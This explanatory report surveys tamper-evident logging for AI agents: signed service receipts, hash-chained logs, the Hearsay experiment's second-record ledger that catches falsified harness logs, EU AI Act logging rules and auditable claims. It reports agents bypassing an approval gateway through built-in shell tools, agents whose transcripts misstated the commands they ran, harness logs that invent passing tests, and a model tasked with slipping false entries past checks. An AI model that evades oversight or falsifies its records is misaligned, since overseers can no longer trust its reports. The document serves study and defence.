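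A match does not cover the payments server's request to the bank, so a receipt for "supplier 118" does not show which account the bank paid. To find out, the firm would need a receipt from the bank or a reply from the payments server that included the account number.

A service can also sign a receipt for a call that never happened, or repeat an old receipt. To deal with repeats, Figuera has the owner count receipts as one event if they share a service key, token, action, request, reply and time to the second. A service could get round this rule by changing the time. The rule could also hide a genuine duplicate, because two identical payments in the same second would count as one unless the replies differed, for example by including separate transaction numbers.

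If someone steals a service's signing key, the thief can forge receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore relies on when the log added a receipt, which the thief does not control. Once the theft is known, the owner rejects everything logged after the key's published revocation time. Forgeries logged between the theft and that time still pass.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and reports that none of them has the receiving service sign. Yet he also writes that in one of the seven, Signet, Model Context Protocol servers sign response receipts with their own keys. Sello and Signet seem to differ more in the separate encryption key for the owner and the public log than in who signs.

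### What the logs cost

A typical entry takes less than a millisecond in all three designs.

| Design | Time per entry | Size of entry | Not included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 0.048 ms | 512 bytes | Submitting the root to the blockchain |
| aiAuthZ | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | None given | The network trip to the gateway |
| Sello | 0.45 ms to create, 0.28 ms to verify | 467 bytes | Submitting the receipt to a public log |

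Figuera measured Sello's speed on a laptop with a simulated log. At the measured speed, an owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of processor time. A real log would add a network delay. He suggests that the service answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background, so the agent doesn't wait for the log.

In the tests of Agent Flight Recorder, plain text logging took a median of 0.020 milliseconds and 272 bytes per event, so the extra protection accounts for a little over half of the recorder's time per event. Building the tree and signing a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch took about 30 milliseconds.

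Using the blockchain also incurs fees. Bindschaedler and colleagues project, from measured usage and assumed prices, that protecting 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Batches of ten events would shorten the unprotected period tenfold but raise the lower figure to $22.95. A firm that already agrees with its auditor on a log or a timestamping service can avoid these fees. The blockchain is useful mainly when two organisations have a dispute and did not choose a neutral record-keeper beforehand.

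The aiAuthZ figure of 0.006 milliseconds is harder to interpret. Kodathala writes in one place that it includes two encrypted database writes and in another that the decision is a local policy evaluation. That would be remarkably fast for two database writes, so the figure may cover only the evaluation.

### Erasing contents without breaking the log

An agent's logs can contain customers' names, messages and bank details, which a firm may later have to delete. Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. Agent Flight Recorder and aiAuthZ avoid this by encrypting the contents, storing them separately, and building the chain from hashes and a few other facts about each event.

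When a retention period ends, aiAuthZ clears the encrypted contents but keeps the row, and adds a new entry to record the erasure. The chain still passes verification, and an auditor can see that the gateway denied a call on a given day but can't read the call's contents. Someone could still use the remaining hash to confirm a guess at a short message such as "ok", unless the hash includes random data, as in AP2.

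Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so that a firm can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. It derives each event's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. Deleting one event's key erases nothing, because the firm can derive it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that to erase an event, the firm must destroy or replace the batch key. But under their published formula, anyone with the master secret could derive the batch key again too. Erasure would work only if the firm also destroyed the master secret or stopped deriving batch keys from it. Destroying a batch key would also make the other 99 events in the batch unreadable unless the firm re-encrypted them first. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether such erasure would satisfy European privacy law.

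Crosby and Wallach's method lets the log's keeper delete whole entries under an agreed rule, such as an age limit, and then prove that no others were deleted. It adds labels to the Merkle tree so that an auditor can check which kinds of entry each deleted branch contained.

A public log like Sello's is meant to be permanent, so the firm cannot remove a receipt from it. The firm could destroy its private key, but that would make all its past receipts unreadable. The encryption covers the hashes of the request and the reply, which prevents outsiders from guessing at them. But outsiders can still see from the log which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. Every service that receives a token can compute its hash and find out which other services the agent has used that token with.

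### Actions without an entry

None of the three designs can guarantee that every action has an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder protects the events it receives, but an action that bypasses it is not recorded. They suggest running the recorder's gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. An operator could then not modify the gateway secretly, but other routes to the same tools might remain.

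In tests with two agent products, Kodathala saw the model bypass the gateway. When the products' built-in shell, file and web tools were left on, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway, so the log would have had no record of it. Kodathala's strongest remedy resembles Fatmi's. Only the gateway holds passwords and keys, and it adds them to a call after approving it. This protects the firm's bank account, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file on its own machine, which requires no password.

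Sello does not cover local actions either, because no outside service receives them. If the firm finds no receipts, the agent may have done nothing, worked only on local files or used services that do not issue receipts. Even a participating service can leave an action, such as a payment, without a receipt if its server answers the call and then crashes before submitting the receipt. The log's operator could also return ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass verification.

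Figuera gives three remedies for a log that withholds receipts. The operator can sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner can download the whole log and search it, or services can submit each receipt to several logs. For agents that avoid participating services, he sketches a scheme in which chosen services issue a receipt every few seconds during a session, whether or not the agent calls them. Missing receipts would then be suspicious. He has not built the scheme, and an operator who controls the network could block the receipts.

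The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera says Sello had no adoption in 2026. Website owners had to accept Certificate Transparency because browsers would otherwise reject their certificates, but nobody has comparable power over the services that agents call. Figuera suggests that payment networks could gain that power by settling an agent's purchase only if the seller has issued a receipt.

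## The Hearsay experiment: checking an agent's log against a second record

A firm can make a second record without waiting for services to issue receipts, by recording what passes between its harness and the model and which programs the harness starts. For *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a recorder and measured how often it exposed a false log. They also tested a hash chain, language models and people on the same task.

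The title refers to the legal rule that a party generally cannot prove a claim by quoting its own earlier out-of-court statement. Dai and colleagues treat a harness's log as that kind of statement. They call a record "evidentiary" only if someone who was not present can check it without trusting whoever wrote it.

The Hearsay experiment tested five open-source coding harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. Each had fourteen software faults to repair. Eight recreated failures from real production systems, such as a "dry run" option that wrote data when it should have changed nothing. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified. Each harness attempted each task twice, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each.

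The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5 (the Claude runs). Dai and colleagues then repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro (the DeepSeek runs). They also repeated 84 of them, on three of the harnesses, with GPT-5.5 (the GPT runs).

### Sixteen frameworks without an outside record

Dai and colleagues also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including the five they ran. For each framework and each property, a model searched the code three times without being told what results the researchers expected, and had to quote the file and lines that supported its score. One property was a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. None of the frameworks fully had this property. Three had part of it, usually a separate append-only audit log, and thirteen had none of it.

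The frameworks averaged 0.71 out of 1 on nine ordinary properties, such as documented ways to extend the software, so the audit was not simply too strict to find anything. A model from another vendor repeated the whole audit and also found no outside record. Two people rescored 33 items, but none of these concerned the outside record, and they agreed with the model on 26, just under the 80 per cent minimum that Dai and colleagues had set. The finding that there was no outside record therefore rests on models reading code, though each score comes with lines that anyone can look up.

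A second scoring placed each framework's main session log on a five-step scale:

| Step | Kind of record | Frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, or one that the framework rewrites or deletes | 14 |
| 1 | One writer that only adds entries, with or without its own hash chain | 2 |
| 2 | A second writer outside the framework, compared with the first | 0 |
| 3 | The same, with the latest hash lodged elsewhere | 0 |
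| 4 | A ledger kept by several parties | 0 |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the integrity of a log on a scale that stops earlier than this one, running from "none" through "append-only" and "hash-chained" to "signed". A harness that signed its own false entries would reach the top of that scale but only step 1 of this one. Even by that easier standard, only two of the approaches surveyed in the paper protected their records cryptographically or made tampering evident.

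The sixteen do not include Claude Code, because its source is not public. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did examine it, along with OpenAI's and Google's command-line agents. In all three, the audited program writes its own transcript to files that its own tools can modify. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) found that high-assurance auditing was also rare among the 70 projects it studied.

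### A valid hash chain over a false log

To test how far a sealed log can be trusted, Dai and colleagues changed the part of aider that writes its log and ran aider 28 times. In 14 runs, aider omitted the model's first reply from the log. In the other 14, it added a closing statement, which the model had never produced, that the model had rerun the tests and that "every test passes". The hash chain over aider's log verified in all 28 runs because, as with Watson's false entries from system-call wrappers, nobody had edited the log after it was written.

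SWE-agent produced incomplete logs even without interference. In the GPT runs, the model requested 412 tool calls through SWE-agent, and 37 of them were missing from the saved logs. The gaps affected 19 of the 28 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that requested several calls at once, which SWE-agent does not accept. It rejected these replies, told the model to try again, and saved neither the replies nor the rejections. Another 14 calls contained an argument that SWE-agent refuses. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two.

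SWE-agent had refused at least 35 of the 37 calls, so most of the calls missing from its logs were attempts, not completed actions. But an investigator checking whether an agent ever tried to delete a customer's records could reach the wrong conclusion if the log omits refused calls.

The problem also varied with the model. When SWE-agent ran on Claude, 4 of the 28 logs had a misleading gap or label, compared with 12 when it ran on DeepSeek. A firm that checked its logs under one model could therefore start losing entries after switching to another, even if it kept the same harness.

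Agents, like harnesses, can falsify records. METR (2026) investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated showed, in some places, different commands from the ones the agent had run.

### What readers noticed

To test whether a careful reader could spot a false log without a second record, Dai and colleagues gave the logs of the Claude runs to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each log came with two files that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code.

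Claude named the fault in 91 per cent of the runs, DeepSeek in 81 per cent and Gemini in 74 per cent. When the readers had only the finished code, none named it in more than 17 per cent. These figures are based on the majority verdict of three grading models. The strictest grader alone would have put the first three at 72, 59 and 49 per cent.

The readers also had to quote the passages that supported their answers, and a program checked who had written each passage. Only 16 to 22 per cent of the quotations came from the two extra files, which were the only sources outside the harness. Many of the rest were the agent's own account of what it had done. Gemini classed 96 per cent of its quotations as resting on more than the agent's word, but by the program's rules only 41 per cent did. For DeepSeek the figures were 94 and 48 per cent, and for Claude 87 and 69 per cent.

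*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found a related weakness in models that grade agents on web tasks. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, while leaving its actions and what it saw unchanged, raised the models' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

For the main test of detection, Dai and colleagues made altered copies of 115 logs by removing, rewriting or inventing an entry. Readers saw the clean and altered copies in separate sessions. Twenty people also judged the copies. Three of them judged each copy, and the majority decided the verdict.

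| Reader | Altered copies noticed | Clean copies flagged | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 (49%) | 6 (5%) | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 (85%) | 48 (42%) | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 (49%) | 23 (20%) | 33 |
| Majority of three people | 42 (37%) | 11 (10%) | 31 |

Subtracting false alarms removes Gemini's large apparent lead over Claude and leaves the two level. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why the subtraction matters. A model judge that was given only a customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of faults that had left the reply unchanged. It could not have detected those faults, because its input was identical to that of a clean run, and it flagged clean runs just as often.

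Dai and colleagues shortened some logs by replacing repeated text with placeholders, which raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten points.

Missing entries were hard to notice, whereas an invented entry can at least clash with the entries around it. Claude flagged 39 per cent of the logs with an entry removed. DeepSeek flagged 22 per cent, hardly more than the 20 per cent of clean logs it flagged.

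The reader's answers also depended on the question. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude what had happened in the 14 aider runs with the invented test report, it quoted the report every time as the agent's own statement. When they asked directly whether each log was faithful, it objected to all 14 because the log contained no test output to support the claim. But it also objected to 5 of 13 honest logs, and it objected to only 7 of the 14 logs from which aider had left out a reply.

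### How the second writer works

Any harness has to call a model and, to get anything done, start programs or change files. Dai and colleagues put a recorder at both points. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, sits between the harness and the model and saves every request and reply. A second recorder captures each process that starts and each file that changes.

Both write to a ledger outside the harness. The ledger is a database that accepts new rows but no edits, with a hash chain and a public timestamp on the latest hash. Another small program copies the harness's own log as the harness writes it, so that comparing the two reveals any later edit.

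*Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a similar choice. A recorder can subscribe to events that the harness emits, or it can run as a proxy that the traffic passes through. Subscribing is simpler to set up, but if the harness fails to emit an event, that event is missing from both records. A proxy does not depend on the harness to emit events.

Next comes the comparison. A program splits the harness's log and the ledger into units, each of which is one piece of text from the model, one set of tool arguments, or one tool output as the harness sent it to the model. Write L for the units in the ledger and R for those in the harness's log. There are two checks:

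- The query lists units in L but not in R, which the harness left out.
- The reverse check lists units in R but not in L, which the harness invented or rewrote.

Here is how they would treat three entries for the joinery firm's agent, again with invented details:

| Entry | In the ledger | In the harness's log | Found by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model requests £1,250 for Northgate Timber | Yes | Yes | Neither |
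| Model requests £900 for a supplier not on the list | Yes | No | Query |
| Model reports that the manager confirmed by phone | No | Yes | Reverse check |

The entries must match word for word, apart from differences in spacing and in how a file format encodes special characters. Each log format needs its own splitting rule, which takes 15 to 26 lines of code. It may also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately logs without sending to the model. The rest of the system takes about 230 lines.

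Because a program does the comparison, it does not depend on anyone's judgement. Giving readers the ledger as extra material had much less effect. Their success at naming the fault changed by about two points at most, and the share of quotations from outside the harness rose by 5 to 12 points.

### Five sets of false logs

Dai and colleagues tried the two checks on progressively harder material. They registered their predictions before each of the later experiments, and 45 of the 59 were correct as written.

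| Logs | False logs reported | Clean logs flagged by the reverse check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aider writing false entries as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies from the Claude runs | 98 of 115 | Not comparable |
| Altered copies from the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, later 1 |
| Altered copies from the GPT runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Altered copies from later GPT runs, cline and opencode | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

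The first row includes all the logs that had passed aider's hash chain check. The second row comes from an easier test, in which the checks could compare an altered log with its clean original, which an auditor would not have, and ignore whatever they found in both. Of the 17 alterations missed, 15 were in SWE-agent's logs, for which nobody had yet written a reverse check.

For the DeepSeek runs, the checks read each log alone. They reported all 28 rewritten entries, 43 of 44 omissions and 38 of 43 inventions. (That this set also contains 115 logs is a coincidence.)

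The reverse check falsely flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs when Dai and colleagues applied only the three kinds of exemption they had named before reading these logs. Most of the 37 were flagged because a harness logs the last tool output of a run but never sends it back to the model, so the ledger has no copy to match. Dai and colleagues had already exempted this in cline's logs, and they now extended the exemption to two other formats. With all the exemptions in place, the reverse check flagged one clean log. That result is not a fair estimate of how the check would do on new logs, because someone who writes exemptions after seeing the false alarms can nearly always make them disappear.

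The GPT runs give a better estimate because this time Dai and colleagues fixed the rules and exemptions, and committed them to their code repository with a hash, before the first run. The checks reported 19 of 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean logs. Rules that never fired would also produce no false alarms, so Dai and colleagues compared each of 199 clean logs from the DeepSeek and GPT runs with the ledger of a different run, and the reverse check flagged them all.

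In 15 of the 84 clean logs, the query found the calls that SWE-agent had dropped. These findings were correct, although nobody had altered the logs.

Dai and colleagues later added GPT runs for cline and opencode under the same rules. The total of 52 out of 56 depends on a decision they made afterwards. Their registered scoring script could not properly read opencode's altered logs, which existed only as text exports of a database, and it found 3 of 8 omissions. After they decoded the exports, the query found all 8. Without that correction, the total would be 47. The query also flagged 6 clean cline logs in which cline had stored a long file in shortened form. An auditor would have to separate differences like these from real omissions.

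Across all five harnesses, the reverse check flagged none of 140 clean logs under rules fixed beforehand. Even if the logs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent, which could mean around twenty false alarms a day for a firm with a thousand daily agent sessions. The logs cover only fourteen tasks, so they are not fully independent, and the true rate could be higher still.

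To test the checks against a deliberate attacker rather than random alterations, Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it, in two rounds, to slip one invention past the checks in each of 50 logs. None of the 65 attempts with newly written text succeeded, but all 35 that exploited a gap in how the reverse check handles repeated material did. A stricter version of the check, with a one-line repair, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the repair had been disclosed to the model. It also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean cline logs, where the original version raised none. The figures in the table come from the original version, without the repair.

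All of this assumes that the harness can reach the model only through the proxy and cannot write rows in the other recorder's name. Dai and colleagues enforced neither condition in the Claude runs. In the GPT runs, they gave the two recorders separate database accounts and blocked all of the harness's network routes except the proxy, and no connection got out any other way.

### When the harness also lies to the model

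The proxy records what the harness sends the model, which may be false. Dai and colleagues created this case with mini-SWE-agent. When a test failed, altered code replaced the result with a pass before either the model or the log received it. The ledger's record of model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the log.

The other recorder revealed the failures that the altered code hid from the log. A program returns a number called an exit code when it finishes, and a failing test run returns a different code from a passing one. Tests failed in 11 of the 14 runs with the altered code, and the exit code contradicted the log in all 11. Comparing the exit code with the log raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

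In two of these runs, the fault remained at the end. When Claude read only the log, it correctly answered that the agent had not fixed the fault. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly answered both times that the agent had fixed it. The false result appeared in both the log and the ledger, and a reader who treats the ledger as independent may give the repetition more weight than it deserves.

### Outputs the ledger never receives

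Changes to the last tool output of a run are hard to detect, even with an accurate ledger. The one rewrite that the checks missed in the main GPT runs made the log show that the final test had passed when it had failed. An exit code can contradict a false pass, but it cannot confirm the rest of the output.

This could matter a good deal to the joinery firm. If paying a supplier is the agent's last action, the payments server's confirmation may be the last output. The harness could then log the wrong confirmation number, and no model traffic would show the error. If the harness contacted the server directly, without starting a separate program, there might be no exit code either.

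The coding tasks did not test this, because they involved no outside services, and in the GPT runs the harness could connect only to the model. An agent that makes payments needs another network connection, which the firm would also have to record. A Sello receipt from the payments server could help supply the missing evidence.

The ledger also has no independent copy of the instructions the harness writes for the model, so the reverse check does not read them.

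### An operator who controls both records

The checks protect against the harness but not against the operator of the recorders, who could rewrite the whole ledger to agree with a false log. The public timestamp exposes only changes made after it, so the operator could falsify the entries before timestamping them.

Model providers may hold a copy of the model calls that the operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the main GPT runs. Every one matched the ledger byte for byte, and running the checks on them gave the same findings. But for the later runs, the provider returned only 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. Dai and colleagues made the main retrieval within 24 hours, whereas a dispute may begin months later, when the provider might no longer have the data. The provider also has no copy of the exit codes, so no outside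 party could confirm the evidence that exposed the false test results.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders that keep their signing keys in protected hardware and number the entries on each channel. The protected keys would make it harder for an operator to forge an entry, and deleting one would leave a gap in the numbering. These protections cover only channels that have a recorder.

The joinery firm can use a ledger it runs itself to help check a harness supplied by someone else. Like the aiAuthZ log, though, such a ledger would do less to convince an outsider who distrusts the firm.

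### Longer tasks and larger logs

Seven-minute repairs are short compared with the tasks firms now give agents. In a longer task, an action may take effect hours after the model requested it, or through a program the harness did not start. A firm would then have two accurate records and still not know which request caused which effect.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, had earlier recorded model traffic and system activity from outside an agent, which slowed its work by about 3 per cent on average. They did not compare these records with the harness's own log. Their tool links an effect to a model's reply by tracing which program started which, matching names and commands, and looking for activity within half a second. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, report that this method fails when the action is delayed or moves to an unrelated program. Their own tool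 labels each exchange with the model and carries the label through files and network connections, with an average overhead below 8 per cent.

Dai and colleagues' proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. Storage is the larger overhead. The ledger needs at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checks, nearly all of it for the second copy of the log. In practice it took 2.78 times, because SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent rewrite their whole log at every step and the recorder kept each version. Saving only the changes would reduce this to about twice the size of the logs. A firm also has to protect the second copy and, when the law requires, find and erase a customer's details in it, even though the database is designed to block deletions.

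## The EU AI Act and the evidence that settles a claim about an agent

European law will require some AI systems to keep logs, but it does not require a second record like the one that exposed false logs in the Hearsay experiment. Many of the technical requirements in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it both after it goes on the market and in use.

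Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the logs must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The provider of an agent that emails job applicants could therefore argue that a log that omits the recipients is appropriate.

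Article 12 also doesn't specify who writes the log. A harness that records its own actions could satisfy the wording, which doesn't mention tampering, signatures or comparison with another record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Records of roles, delegation and oversight would help an investigator, but a harness could omit or falsify them as easily as any other entry.

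### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk requirements were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that deadline, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. Article 12 now applies from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification and screening job applicants.
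- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as some medical devices.

The amendment moved machinery out of the group of products that the Act regulates directly. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private firm could still be using an older high-risk agent without Article 12 logs after that date. The joinery firm's payment agent would probably not count as high-risk.

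Two standards are meant to supply the technical detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is an international standard on what AI systems should be able to log. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part is numbered prEN 18229-1, builds on it for Europe. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard maps its contents to the Act, so a firm that follows the finished version can benefit from a presumption that it complies.

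Neither standard was final at the end of September 2026, though the international one had reached its final draft. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the enquiry on the European draft as opening on 28 May and closing on 27 July. By late September, that draft was under approval. The European draft covers the storage, retention and protection of logs, and sets requirements for deciding which events to record.

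### Turning a statement into a claim

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, ask which records would settle a claim that a firm makes about its agent. They found no answer in the guidance they could read, which did not include either logging standard. They call a claim auditable if the auditor can obtain the records and four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The method comes from professional assurance, in which an accountant checks that suitable criteria and evidence exist before accepting the job.

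Their worked example concerns a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The records are invented for teaching, and nobody ran an agent to produce them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", which Zhao and colleagues turn into an auditable claim:

| Element | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash |
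| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log, written by the agent; grant log, written by the authorization server; delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | One of the three verdicts below |

The authorization server records the grants it issues. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, a server that computes the hash of each attachment itself. Separate teams export the two servers' logs, so the team running the agent does not control them.

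The new claim is narrower than the original statement. It allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient, and it leaves out emails without attachments. If the agent pasted a confidential document into the body of an email, P-7 would not require anyone to approve that email. The auditable claim could therefore be true while the firm's public statement was false. A firm that passes such an audit should publish the narrower wording.

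There are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email in scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the log that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the records show that every email in scope was captured and that each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

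### The email audit in five states

Zhao and colleagues take the claim through five states of evidence, labelled A to E:

| State | Evidence | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The agent's settings, with an approval step switched on | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | Email tx-19: all three logs agree | This email met P-7 |
| C | Email tx-23: a confirmation in the agent's chat window, a delivery, and no grant in a complete grant log | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
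| D | Email tx-31: no grant in the agent log, and an hour of the grant log lost | This email is undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a delivery log with four | The fourth email is undecidable |

In state A, the auditor can see that the agent may email any address and that the firm configured an approval step. Neither fact shows which emails went out in March or whether anyone approved them.

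State B adds the records for tx-19. The authorization server recorded that a user called Alvarez approved a grant at 10:02:11. The agent logged the email three seconds later under that grant, and the gateway delivered it a second after that. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs. This settles the question for one email, but the auditor still has to match every other March delivery to a grant.

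For tx-23, sent to a press address on 6 March, the agent logged only that Alvarez had confirmed the email in its chat window. The gateway delivered the attachment, but the authorization server had no grant for it. This delivery without a grant is enough to contradict the claim about the whole month. Alvarez may have meant to send the email and clicked the button knowing what it contained, but P-7 required a grant.

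In state D, a storage migration had destroyed the grant log for the hour in which the agent sent tx-31. The entry in the agent log listed no grant and lacked the identifier that should link it to the other records. The grant may never have existed, or its record may have been lost with the grant log, so Zhao and colleagues treat the lost hour as a record-keeping fault and don't report a violation of P-7.

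P-7 lets a person approve an email well before the agent sends it, so if the lost hour of the grant log fell before 6 March, it could have hidden a grant for tx-23, and the verdict on the month would have been undecidable. The example holds only if the hour was lost later, as the numbering of the emails suggests. An auditor with real records would have to find out how far back a valid grant could date and check the log for that whole period.

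The agent's log in state E is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification, but it contains only three of the four emails with attachments that the gateway delivered from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the same account. In state C, the agent's own log entry showed that it had sent the email, but in state E there is no entry for the fourth email. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway record which program sent each email, so that an auditor could tell an unlogged action by the agent from an ordinary email by an employee.

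### A confirmation and a grant

The distinction that decides tx-23 appears in an IETF draft on identity management for agents, known as AIMS. The draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), applies existing standards for logins and permissions to agents. An IETF working group adopted it, and by 9 September 2026 a working-group document had replaced it. Zhao and colleagues use version 00 of that document, which keeps the wording on confirmations and still has seven minimum audit fields. The document remains a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

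A confirmation happens inside the agent's own software, where the harness shows a button and records the user's click. To issue a grant, the authorization server asks the user to sign in and approve the requested access, then records the decision and gives the agent a token to present to the service it is calling. The harness could log a click that never happened, but it cannot add a grant to the authorization server's log.

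According to Kasselman and colleagues, confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The harness has to tie each confirmation to a grant before the agent uses a protected service. For example, the authorization server could notify the user's phone, where the user could approve the action without revealing a password to the agent. The existing protocol for this does not fit well when the need for approval arises partway through a task, and Kasselman and colleagues say more design work may be needed.

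A grant can still be too broad to show what a person approved. Access tokens can typically be used for many transactions, so a grant to "send email" might cover any recipient and any attachment. P-7 requires the grant to name both the recipient and the attachment, whereas AIMS leaves such policies to each organisation.

The minimum audit fields have a similar gap. They cover:

- the agent
- the user or system it acts for
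- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier linking related records
- any assessment of risk
- any later withdrawal of access

None of these fields has to contain the arguments that set an action's effect. The joinery firm could meet the minimum with an entry that showed its agent had asked to send a payment and received permission at 14:06, but omitted the payee and the amount. Kasselman and colleagues describe a short-lived token that can carry a transaction's amount and becomes useless if the amount changes. But the token's issuer adds the amount, so the token does not show that a person approved that amount.

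Zhao and colleagues propose adding the arguments to the minimum fields and binding each approval to the exact arguments it covers. They also want guidance to require each organisation to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records regularly. To limit the effect on privacy, the second record would hold only the fields needed for the decision.

### Two worlds with the same log

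The email audit relies on judgement about particular records, but Zhao and colleagues also prove that some kinds of evidence can never support a claim. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave out actions but never records one that did not happen.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records.
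- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it.

A "world" in this model is one possible history of the period, including its records. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Suppose the agent's log contains two emails, a and b, and a person approved a grant for each. In World 1, the agent sent only those two, so the claim is true. In World 2, it also sent a third email, c, without a grant and left it out of the log, so the claim is false. The log is identical in both worlds, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same result in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

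By the same-records lemma, no sound rule can decide a claim if the same records fit both a world where it is true and one where it is false. The delivery log distinguishes the two worlds here because it contains c in World 2. It shows only that the agent sent c, so the auditor also needs a complete grant log to establish that nobody approved it.

Three corollaries follow:

1. **Coverage:** a sound rule can never support the claim if, in every world, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any independent record.
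2. **Authorization:** if the policy requires a person to approve each action and its effect-setting arguments, the independent records must show that approval for every action. The agent's own record of a click is not enough, and neither is a grant that omits the amount when the policy requires one.
3. **Integrity and completeness:** signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the agent's log do not remove the problem in the first corollary. In World 2, the agent never submitted c, so the entries for a and b still pass every check.

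The assumption that an agent never invents an action is generous, given the falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in. The corollaries hold without it, because an agent that can also invent entries only adds to the worlds a rule must allow for. The contradiction in state C is less secure, because the gateway showed only the agent's account and the auditor relied on the agent's own entry to establish who sent tx-23. If someone could have invented that entry to cover an email a person sent, tx-23 would be as undecidable as the fourth email.

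Independence is also limited here, because the same firm runs the agent, the gateway and the authorization server. A customer who suspects the firm would need an outside record, such as the recipient's copy of the email. The assumption about signed-in accounts excludes cases where someone uses a stolen password or a colleague's unlocked computer, which an auditor might have to consider.

### One violation against every email

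Sets make the difference between refuting and supporting the claim easier to see. Write S for the emails in scope that the agent sent, G for the emails covered by a valid grant, and L for the emails in scope that appear in the agent log. The claim is that every member of S is also in G:

S ⊆ G

Under the model, the agent may omit emails from L but does not invent them, so L ⊆ S. Any email in L but not in G is therefore also in S but not in G, and one such email makes the claim false. If the agent sent 200 emails in March, proof of one violation would be enough to disprove the claim, even if the firm had lost the records for the other 199.

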